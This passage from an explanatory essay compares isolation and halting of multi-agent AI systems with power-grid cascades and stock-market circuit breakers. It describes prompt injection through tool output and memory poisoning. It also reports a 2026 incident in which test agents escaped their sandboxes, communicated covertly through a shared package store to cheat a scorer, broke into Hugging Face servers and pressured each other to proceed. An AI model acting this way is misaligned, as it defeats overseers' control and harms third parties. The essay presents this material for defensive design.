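| 4 | 50% | 21% |
| 6 | 75% | 54% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Larger systems have many more combinations. AWS's Route 53, a service that translates website names into network addresses, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. There are about 730 billion possible sets of four, and AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

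With agents, shuffle sharding can make silent failures worse. Suppose the eight workers are agents that keep a memory between clients, and a document from one client plants a false claim in the memories of both its agents. Other clients of those agents then receive wrong answers instead of errors, so their software doesn't switch to the other agent in their pair. A quarter of clients use an affected agent if the pairs are fixed, but 46% do if they are shuffled, because 13 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one. Starting each client's work with an empty memory would avoid this, but the agents would lose anything useful they had learned.

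### Boundaries in a system of agents

Separate compute and quotas stop a stuck agent from slowing down the others, but they don't stop mistakes that use few resources, such as the false forecast or a single payment to the wrong account.

Separate credentials and tools limit what an agent can do, whatever text it reads. If the forecasting agent's key gives access to sales records but not to the ordering system, hostile text cannot make it place an order. In a column for the trade publication SC Media, Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, gives the example of an agent that checks invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details should need separate authorisation, which the surrounding software enforces. One agent can still influence another, however. The procurement agent has a legitimate key to the ordering system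 and will use it to act on a false forecast.

Network boundaries control which computers an agent can contact. They can prevent it from fetching hostile web pages, sending company data to outsiders or connecting directly to another team's agents. But a useful agent needs access to some service, such as a database or a software repository, and it can reach whatever that service can contact on its behalf. If two agents can write to the same service, they can probably exchange messages through it.

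The last boundary concerns context and messages. Designers can give each agent only the information its task needs, and give each group its own shared memory, because failures often spread between compartments through memory they have in common. They can also replace free text with fixed fields. A forecast that consists of a product code, a date and a number cannot carry an instruction to ignore company policy, though it can still contain a wrong number, such as 105,000 instead of 10,500.

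### Why one guarded interface is not enough

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) organizes this research by five interfaces across which information or control passes: between user and agent, between agent and tools, between an agent's decisions and their execution, between one agent and another, and between the whole system and its environment. It classifies each failure by the interface where isolation first broke down, which may be several steps before the harm appears.

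Suppose a supplier's web page contains a hidden request for payment to a new account. A search tool returns the page to the forecasting agent, which treats the request as an instruction and includes it in its report. The procurement agent trusts the report and makes the payment. A guard on the payment system receives a valid request from an authorised agent, and a guard on messages receives what looks like one agent telling another about a supplier's new bank details, which suppliers do sometimes change. In the survey's terms, isolation first failed when a tool's output became an instruction, and the later interfaces treated the result as legitimate.

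Jing and colleagues prefer to enforce boundaries through the system's structure rather than through instructions in an agent's prompt. In this example, the payment software could be set to accept account numbers only from a register that no agent can edit, and this limit would apply however the request came about.

A second difficulty is that hostile text may reach an agent by several routes. If it has to pass two checks, each of which misses 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both, provided the checks fail independently. Alternative routes instead raise the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a filter on messages lets 5% of attacks through, but the agents also share an unfiltered folder through which 60% succeed. An attacker who tries both succeeds 62% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.40). Improving the filter until it misses only 1% reduces this to 60.4%, so almost any work on the folder would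 be a better use of the engineers' time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, checks whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach an internal store of software packages.

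The agents discovered they could communicate through this store. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

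According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

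OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from one of those products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way, but a better guide to what a compartment must withstand when the other protections are absent or fail.

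The numbers are also approximate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's account of the incident.

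Three isolation boundaries depended on the same service, the package store. The store could reach the internet, so agents that exploited its flaws could too. It gave agents a place to leave messages, and METR notes that it was not built to keep users' activity separate. Load could also spread through it, and on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from agents put it out of service.

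Engineers responded to that outage by removing a credential that many sandboxes had shared and blocking the routes they knew about. Rebuilding the store also erased an earlier message board. The credential boundary had improved when testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents still had a common place to write, and by the next day they had set up a new board using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

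Communication matters because it lets agents combine discoveries, so a group can be dangerous even if its members would almost certainly fail alone. In a hypothetical example, an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. An isolated agent makes all three with probability one in a billion, so even among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any succeeds is about one in a million. If the agents share what they find, each discovery has to be made by only one of them. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is about 70%, so the group has all three with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

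Messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Xie and colleagues found that false claims spread more readily when they sounded urgent, and this kind of pressure may work similarly.

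OpenAI stopped the evaluation and some training, then began to rebuild its boundaries. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines instead of containers. The containers shared their host's operating system kernel, and on 19 July agents used a publicly known flaw in that kernel to take control of a host. OpenAI is also adding two independent layers of network isolation and restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. High-risk work is no longer allowed to reach the internet through another system.

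Karliner similarly argues in his column that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. Researchers at the company he runs had presented seven cases in which coding agents escaped restrictions through trusted software outside their sandboxes. The company benefits from such concerns, but the package store fits his description well.

### The same model in every compartment

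OpenAI recommends independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat each one separately. Independence is harder to achieve among agents. The model behind most of the attack was in training while agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI believes this training rewarded some unauthorised communication and probably made the model more likely to think of a message board. Every copy of the model therefore had the same tendency, even in separate sandboxes.

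Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause defeats several compartments at once. Suppose the manufacturer has ten factories, each with its own team of agents and no links between teams. Head office sends all ten the same bar chart, and every forecasting agent runs on the same model. If that model misreads the chart, all ten factories may order materials for 105,000 units. The blast radius would then be 100%, even though no error spread from one factory to another.

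Even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk that all cells fail together. Suppose each of four cells has a 10% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all four fail on the same day with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If a tenth of each cell's failures come from a cause that affects all four, the probability is about 1%, a hundred times higher. Adding more cells would barely reduce that probability.

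Releasing a new model to one cell at a time helps with weaknesses that appear quickly, but not with those that stay hidden until the model is in every cell or those that the old and new models share.

Using different models in different compartments changes how failures are distributed more than how many there are. If four compartments with a 10% failure rate run the same model and always fail together, there is a 10% chance of losing all four and a 90% chance of losing none. With four models whose failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all four falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 34%. Different models suit a manufacturer that can operate with three of its four factories. They are a poor choice if every compartment holds the same customer records, because an attacker then has to defeat only the weakest model.

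Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In Li's experiments on retries, six of the most capable models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. If the two situations are equally common, the average error rate is about 28%. Two models with unrelated errors would then both fail in about 8% of cases. But because both models fail mostly in the same situation, they would fail together in about 16% of cases, even if their errors within each situation were unrelated.

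However, the misleading label that Liu and colleagues tested led GPT-5.6 Luna to use a wrong key in most trials but never misled Sol or Terra, two models from the same company. Comparing Luna's choice with that of either other model would usually have exposed the error. Neither experiment measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to the same question, which a designer would need to know.

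Separation matters because some defences rely on agreement among agents. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose giving the same subtask to a group of agents and choosing the answer most similar in meaning to a large enough subset of the others. They expect sound answers to resemble one another more than an attacker's answers do, so the method requires most of the group to be sound. This is a reasonable defence against one or two compromised agents. But agents that share a misreading also give similar answers, so five agents that report 105,000 units would outvote one that correctly reports 10,500.

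The extra check can be a short program instead of another language model. A program that rejects any forecast more than three times last month's sales would probably have caught the misread chart, whichever models the team used. It would also reject a correct forecast of a genuine surge in demand, but it would not misread bar charts as the forecasting agent did.

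## Disconnection in power grids and the load it moves elsewhere

Cutting a link stops a fault from crossing it, but the work that used the link usually moves to the parts that are still connected and can overload them. Power engineers have long dealt with this problem, because load on a grid moves almost instantly and this has turned local faults into blackouts affecting tens of millions of people.

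### Relays and breakers on a transmission line

A high-voltage line has a protective relay and a circuit breaker at each end. The relay measures the current and voltage, and if they suggest a fault, it signals the breaker to open and stop the current. A typical fault is a short circuit, which happens, for example, when a line touches a tree. The current then rises sharply and the voltage falls. The most common kind of relay therefore divides one by the other to get the line's apparent impedance,

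Z = V / I,

and trips if Z stays too low for a set time.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes three settings, called zones, for these relays. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 extends well past the far end of the line and waits one or two seconds before tripping, as a backup in case equipment closer to the fault doesn't work.

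A badly overloaded line also has a high current and a low voltage. If the current is 20% above the line's rating and the voltage is 9% below normal, Z is only 76% of its value at the rated current and normal voltage. A drop in Z like this can make a zone 3 relay respond as if there were a distant short circuit.

Relays keep lines from overheating and turbines from breaking by disconnecting them, but opening a line does not reduce the demand for electricity. The power it carried immediately takes other routes, dividing among them according to their impedance. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could lose any one major line or generator without overloading the rest, a rule known as the N-1 criterion. After a loss, they have to readjust the system so that it could survive another.

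The Northeast blackout of 1965 shows how quickly a group of lines can fail without that margin. Five lines carried power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto. The load on one exceeded the setting of a backup relay, which the operators did not know about, and the relay opened the line. The other four took over its load and tripped one after another within 2.5 seconds. The resulting power swings blacked out much of the Northeast, affecting 30 million people.

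### How the 2003 blackout spread

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio, on lines run by the utility FirstEnergy. Three major lines failed within 37 minutes, all because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. A fourth failed 24 minutes later for a different reason.

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
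| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis-Star | About 120% | Relay treated overload as a fault |

Each line failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna-Juniper failed, the load on Star-South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. Once the first three lines were gone, power flowed onto smaller lines that could not carry it. These heated up, sagged into whatever was below them and failed. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working at 14:14, and its operators did not begin to recognise the problem until about 15:45.

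The loss of the Sammis-Star line was the turning point. The line had no short circuit, but its high current and low voltage brought the impedance measured by its zone 3 relay within the relay's tripping range. In less than five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays with similar settings. With its usual routes cut, power surged through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario to reach Detroit and Cleveland. Relays on other lines responded to the surge as if it were a fault, and protective systems shut down generators. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had stopped, and the blackout covered an area where about 50 million people lived.

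The relays worked as their owners had set them. The Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and 3 relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout but did not cause it. Without those trips, the overloaded lines might have lasted 15 minutes to an hour, which could have given operators time to reduce demand. The investigators could not predict precisely how long the lines would have lasted, but one smaller line had carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it failed.

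Disconnection also helped end the cascade. Once the lines around the Northeast had opened, the region could no longer draw power from the south and west, and most of the eastern grid stayed on. The swings also weakened with distance, and denser high-voltage networks absorbed them better.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Excessive voltage can start a cascade, as can cutting off overloaded lines. It caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls this the first blackout of its kind on the European system.

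Reactive power moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power on the day of the blackout, so each one that disconnected let the voltage rise further. More generators then reached the voltage at which their own protection switched them off.

The first major loss, 355 megawatts (MW) in Granada, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spain and Portugal lost all their demand on the mainland grid, which the trade publication Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The three initial losses equalled only about 6% of that demand.

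The ENTSO-E panel found several interacting causes. Many renewable generators did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants did not provide the voltage control the rules required. Staff had to switch other voltage-control equipment by hand, which took too long. Many generators' protection settings also broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations on the grid, partly by reducing the load on transmission lines. But lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage, so this left less room for the later voltage rise. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise blames voltage control and says that a lack of inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in speed) did not cause the incident. Red Eléctrica has a stake in who is blamed, but its account agrees with the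 independent panel's on the importance of voltage.

### Shedding demand

Grids also have defences that protect the whole system. The most important is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

One common scheme disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls. Generators on a connected grid turn in step, producing current at 60 hertz (cycles a second) in North America. When demand exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency drops. Relays typically cut off a first block of customers at 59.3 hertz and further blocks if the frequency keeps falling. They cut off the last block just above 57.5 hertz, where generators start to shut down to avoid damage. Each relay can measure the frequency locally, so nobody in a control room has to notice the problem.

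Another version of load shedding responds to low voltage, and Cleveland and Akron did not have it in 2003. The Task Force used a model to calculate that cutting 1,500 MW of demand in that area before Sammis-Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. Load shedding has also worked in practice. On 2 July 1996, a line failure in Idaho led to a blackout across the western United States. When similar conditions returned the next day, an operator contained the problem by shedding load by hand.

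Operators need to shed load early, because the amount they must shed grows with each line they lose. But they may hesitate, since the customers they cut off will complain and nobody can see the blackout they prevented. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines.

Automatic shedding worked in some places and failed in others. During the 2003 cascade, New York shed more than 10,600 MW, but New York City still lost power. The power swings were very large, and many generators had settings that shut them down before load shedding could restore the balance.

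Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* describes how grid frequency in Spain and Portugal fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48, triggering load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers. Shedding helps only when the grid is short of power, so it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces demand, but it also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which can raise the voltage further.

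### Islands and restoration

An electrical island is a part of the grid that has separated from the rest and supplies itself. It survives if its generators can meet its demand. When New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces separated from the grid in 2003, they had nearly enough generation because New England had been exporting power, and most of that area kept its electricity. The island around New York City had been importing power, and it collapsed.

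Engineers sometimes plan islands in advance. During the blackout of 2 July 1996, relays separated the western grid into five planned islands, which were meant to reduce the number of customers affected and speed up restoration. In a 1982 blackout, a similar scheme worked too slowly, and the western grid broke into four islands instead of the planned two.

The Task Force also considered whether a region could have cut itself off before the surge arrived in 2003, and advised against such a scheme. Separating could itself have caused dangerous swings, and no event that day would have given a clear enough signal in time. Québec was largely unaffected because direct-current links connected it to its neighbours. These links can carry power without passing on swings in frequency, but they also prevent the two sides from instantly supporting each other when a generator fails.

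Surviving islands make it easier to restore the rest of the grid. One in western New York, which still served about 5,700 MW of demand, became the base for restoring power in New York and Ontario. Without such an island, operators must begin with generators that can start without outside power. They add customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand balanced, and then connect the resulting islands to one another. After the 2025 blackout, according to Digital Substation, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

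Reconnecting too soon can cause another failure. After New England separated from the rest of the grid in 2003, many customers' equipment switched back on automatically, which lowered the voltage and put parts of the island at risk of collapse. Operators had to disconnect about 500 MW of load manually. Operators also have to synchronize two islands before joining them. During the cascade, one Michigan line reconnected automatically when its two sides were 70 degrees out of phase, because it had no relay to check the phase difference. Such a mismatch can damage generators, though the investigators found no evidence of damage to those nearby.

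### Models of overload

Researchers have tried to find out which networks are prone to overload cascades. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a simple model in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load L is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L,

where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. If a node fails, the traffic finds new shortest paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails too, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

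The outcome depends heavily on how evenly the network spreads its load. If a few nodes carry most of the traffic, losing a random node usually does little harm, but losing one of the busiest can break up most of the network. Networks with an even load are much more robust. The model simulates a real grid poorly, because real power takes every available path, not just the shortest. But it explains why a system can survive many random failures and then collapse after losing one hub.

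Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that deliberately removing more nodes can make a cascade smaller, but only if they are removed right after the first failure, before the overload spreads. The best nodes to remove are those with the lowest loads, because they create traffic for the rest of the network but carry little of it themselves. Removing certain heavily overloaded links can also help. As with load shedding on a power grid, each deliberate removal is itself a loss, so the defence is worthwhile only if it saves more nodes than it sacrifices.

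In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) studied how closely two networks should be connected. In their model, units of load land on random nodes. A node that reaches its capacity passes one unit to each of its neighbours, which may then reach capacity too. A few units disappear along the way, so the load doesn't build up forever.

Adding a few connections between two separate networks reduced the risk of very large cascades in either one, because each could pass some of its excess load to the other. Adding too many increased the risk again, because cascades could cross more easily and the extra connections let the combined system hold more load, which made the largest cascades bigger. The best number of connections was somewhere in between and depends on the networks, so the result does not give engineers a figure for a particular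 grid or team of agents.

### Quarantining one agent of five

Suppose the manufacturer has five interchangeable agents that process supplier invoices. Each handles 18 tasks an hour and can handle up to 20. One starts to make mistakes, so the software quarantines it and moves its work to the other four, which now receive 22.5 tasks an hour each. If the overload causes another agent to fail, the remaining three receive 30 each.

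| Agents working | Tasks per agent each hour, without shedding | Tasks to shed each hour to keep every agent at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 |

If the manufacturer sheds 10 tasks an hour as soon as the first agent goes offline, the other four stay at 20 each. If it waits until a second agent fails, it has to shed three times as many. The software that assigns the work should therefore calculate the new load before it disconnects an agent, and reduce the incoming work at the moment it disconnects it.

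Alternatively, the team could keep enough spare capacity to lose an agent without shedding anything. When one of n equally loaded agents leaves, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). To absorb this, an agent's spare capacity α, as a fraction of its normal load, must satisfy

α ≥ 1/(n − 1).

Five agents need 25% spare capacity to meet the N-1 criterion, but these have only 11%. They would meet it if each normally handled 16 tasks an hour. In a team of ten, each agent could keep handling 18, because the other nine would handle exactly 20 each if one left.

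Two teams of five could get the same benefit by sharing their work, but sharing would also expose each team to the other's failures. Suppose two agents fail in one team. If the teams are separate, that team's three remaining agents face 30 tasks an hour each, while the other team's agents stay at 18. If the teams share work, all eight remaining agents face 22.5 and are overloaded. This is a small version of the trade-off that Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht found.

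A badly chosen breaker can spread the overload, much as the zone 3 relays did. Suppose a breaker cuts off any agent that leaves a new task waiting for more than ten minutes. If each agent receives 22.5 tasks an hour and finishes 20, its queue grows by 2.5 tasks an hour. Each task takes three minutes, so the wait reaches ten minutes after about 80 minutes. All four agents reach the limit at about the same time, although none is faulty. When the first breaker opens, that agent's work moves to the other three and pushes them over the limit too.

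The breaker should respond differently to overload than to bad output. An agent that gives wrong answers may need to stop completely, but an overloaded agent can usually keep working if it gets fewer tasks. Software can distinguish the two problems by measuring queues and errors separately. Teams of agents have no equivalent of grid frequency, which every relay can measure for itself, so the software has to collect queue lengths from all the agents or send their work through a shared gateway.

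### Where the analogy fails

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, but most tasks can wait. If the manufacturer quarantines one agent for two hours and sheds nothing, the other four fall behind by 20 tasks. Once the fifth returns, the team can handle 100 tasks an hour against 90 arriving, so it clears the backlog in another two hours. An overloaded agent therefore doesn't have to fail the way an overloaded line does. This only works if the tasks don't expire and callers don't resend them while waiting. Resending could turn the backlog into a retry storm.

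The manufacturer can also start a sixth agent much faster than a utility can build a power station. But the new agent needs capacity from the model service, which may already be the bottleneck. It should start without the faulty agent's context, or it may make the same mistakes.

Power divides among the available lines, whereas software can copy a message to any number of agents. Copying makes it easy to give a replacement agent the records it needs, but it can also multiply the work. A coordinator that responds to errors by sending every invoice to two agents doubles the load from 90 tasks an hour to 180. A model that moves a fixed load around the network would not include this increase.

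The analogy is weakest for false claims, because they aren't conserved. An agent that passes on the forecast of 105,000 units still has it, and cutting a link doesn't force the claim onto the remaining links. Disconnecting an agent can therefore overload its colleagues while protecting them from its errors.

Cutting links can still affect the spread of errors indirectly. The rates that Xie and colleagues fitted suggest that the remaining links may pass on errors more readily, and overloaded agents may skip their checks. In the five-agent team, shedding 10 invoices an hour leaves the other four agents time for those checks, provided that each agent's capacity of 20 tasks an hour already allows for checking.

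## Trading halts and pauses of a whole system

Cutting off one part of a system moves its work to the others. Stopping every part at once avoids this. Stock exchanges do it when prices fall very quickly, and OpenAI did something similar with its most capable models in September 2026. A full halt stops healthy parts along with faulty ones, and restarting them all can cause new problems.

### How exchanges halt trading

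US markets introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23% in one day. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the older rules were triggered when the Dow fell by 10%, 20% and 30%. The current rules measure falls in the S&P 500, a much broader index, from the previous day's close.

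| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Single shares have their own limits. Under rules that the SEC approved in June 2010, exchanges stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. These halts began only after some trades had happened at bad prices. The price bands that replaced them, known as limit up-limit down, block trades too far from the share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies the band is normally 5% on either side, so one mistaken order does little harm. If sustained pressure keeps the best available price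 at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

An exchange can also pause a single market when it expects a cascade of sales, whereas market-wide halts begin only after prices have fallen. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop order, and so on. The futures exchange CME has software that checks whether the waiting stop orders would push the price beyond a set range, and pauses trading before they can.

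### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known use of CME's pause came on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A report that September by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, reconstructed the events.

At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greece, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500), worth about $4 billion. It was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

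This rule created a feedback loop. Automated traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the wider imbalance. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. Intermediaries had to absorb the remaining 30,000.

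At 2:45:28, CME's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover, according to a passage from the report quoted in Drum (2010). The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause did not work by removing the original seller. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave other participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in that explanation, but the regulators' slides (SEC, 2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

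The timing suggests that the pause helped, but the price may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it, and nobody can test that. The pause also failed to protect individual shares. A second shortage of buyers, this time for those shares, began at about 2:45, and some sold for a penny.

An advisory committee to the regulators later said the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That seems right, because a trading program can notice an unusually low price in a few seconds, but people need much longer to find out whether a bank has failed.

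### Why traders might sell before a halt

Proponents argue that halts give people time to gather information, arrange money and place orders. Without a halt, the fastest traders set the price, and slower investors who would buy at that price may never get the chance.

The main argument against them is that traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being trapped. Suppose an investor plans to sell this afternoon. Selling now would cost s, because the price is temporarily low. Being unable to sell during a halt would cost H, and the chance of a halt is q. The investor should sell now if

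qH > s.

If s is 0.5% of the investment and H is 4%, the investor sells early once the chance of a halt exceeds 12.5%. That sale lowers the price a little and makes a halt more likely. Investors with a larger s then have a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains how the effect can arise among rational investors. In one version of the model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Because nobody can trade during a halt, an investor in debt could be ruined by bad news that arrives during one. The optimists therefore sell shares to reduce their debts before the threshold is reached, but the pessimists buy only at a lower price. The share price falls and becomes more volatile, which makes a halt more likely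 than it would be from the bad news alone.

A small rise in volatility can make a large fall in price much more likely. If a price follows a simple random walk and typically moves 2% in a day, the chance that it falls 7% at some point during the day is about 1 in 2,100. If the typical movement is 2.5%, the chance is about 1 in 200.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like a strong case of the magnet effect. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 5% threshold and then, within minutes of trading resuming, the 7% threshold. On 7 January, both halts occurred within half an hour of the market opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

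In the US, by contrast, an industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm, although its members included the exchanges that run the halts. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days that month, two of them in the same week, as Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* described at the time. The S&P 500 closed between 5% and 12% down on those days and never reached the 13% threshold. Market-wide halts had occurred on only one earlier day, in October 1997, as Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* notes.

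These cases conflict less than they appear to. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so investors who could trade again after China's first halt had good reason to expect a second. Three of the four US halts came within minutes of the opening, which left traders very little time to sell faster as the first threshold approached, so those three are poor tests of the magnet effect before a first halt. No one can observe how either market would have traded on the same day without a halt, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

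### Other venues and reopening auctions

A halt on one exchange can send orders to another, and if that exchange has fewer buyers, the same sales can push the price down further. The regulators' 2010 slides list two events that could divert orders in this way on the afternoon of the flash crash. The New York Stock Exchange briefly slowed automatic trading in more and more shares, and other exchanges declared "self help", which allows an exchange to stop routing orders to one that is responding slowly.

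The single-share halts introduced that June therefore applied on every US exchange at once. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes, however, that derivatives have no market-wide halts of their own, although at least some derivatives exchanges stop trading when the stock market does.

Exchanges reopen with an auction after a halt. Many orders build up during the halt, and if the exchange processed them in order of arrival, a few early sales could set off another fall. In the auction, the exchange collects orders without matching them, publishes the likely opening price, and lets traders respond. It then chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands.

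| Possible price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $94 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $96 | 700 | 450 | 450 |
| $98 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| $100 | 300 | 800 | 300 |

In this invented example the share reopens at $98. Everyone who trades in the auction gets that price, so there is little to gain from being a millisecond faster. If sellers greatly outnumber buyers, the exchange can delay the reopening to wait for more orders.

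### Deciding when to halt a group of agents

Suppose the manufacturer now has 1,000 agents across its factories. A circuit breaker on each agent would miss a problem that is mild in each one but widespread. A system-wide halt needs an aggregate signal, just as stock market halts depend on the S&P 500. One candidate is the number of agents that raise an alarm in the same hour.

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any hour, about 10 raise one in a normal hour. If the alarms were independent, 25 or more would occur in the same hour about once in 24,000 hours, or 2.7 years, so a threshold of 25 would rarely pause the system by mistake. But agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, and so do their monitors, so a harmless change in the format of a database could easily set off hundreds of alarms.

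A count also misses a single agent that does something serious. Halting for that reason requires a separate trigger, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network. Whether to stop everything then depends on how likely the other agents are to have the same flaw. If an hour's halt costs $5,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 0.5%, so people who wait until they are fairly sure will usually wait too long.

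It therefore makes sense to let any monitor or member of staff stop the agents, but to require more people to approve a restart. An attacker could then easily stop the whole business by causing false alarms. The manufacturer could limit the damage by keeping automatic halts short unless a person extends them.

The halt must also cover substitute models. Many developers use gateways that switch to another company's model when the first stops responding, as in the tests by Pandey and Singh. Such a gateway could treat a deliberate halt as an outage and send every conversation, including the faulty ones, to the other provider, just as trading can move elsewhere when only one exchange halts.

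### Leaving actions unfinished

Stopping a stock market is simpler than stopping a system of agents, because a trade has either happened or not, and traders can cancel orders that are still waiting. An agent may be partway through several actions that depend on one another. If a halt stops a procurement agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts.

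The surrounding software can treat actions differently according to how far they have got:

- It cancels actions that have not started.
- It stops and undoes reversible actions, such as a draft order or a change to a file.
- It lets an irreversible action finish, records the result, and then stops the agent.

The last rule gives a hostile agent a little more time, so it should cover only a single action already under way, with a fixed time limit, and not the rest of the agent's task. Idempotency keys make it safe to retry a payment that the halt interrupted.

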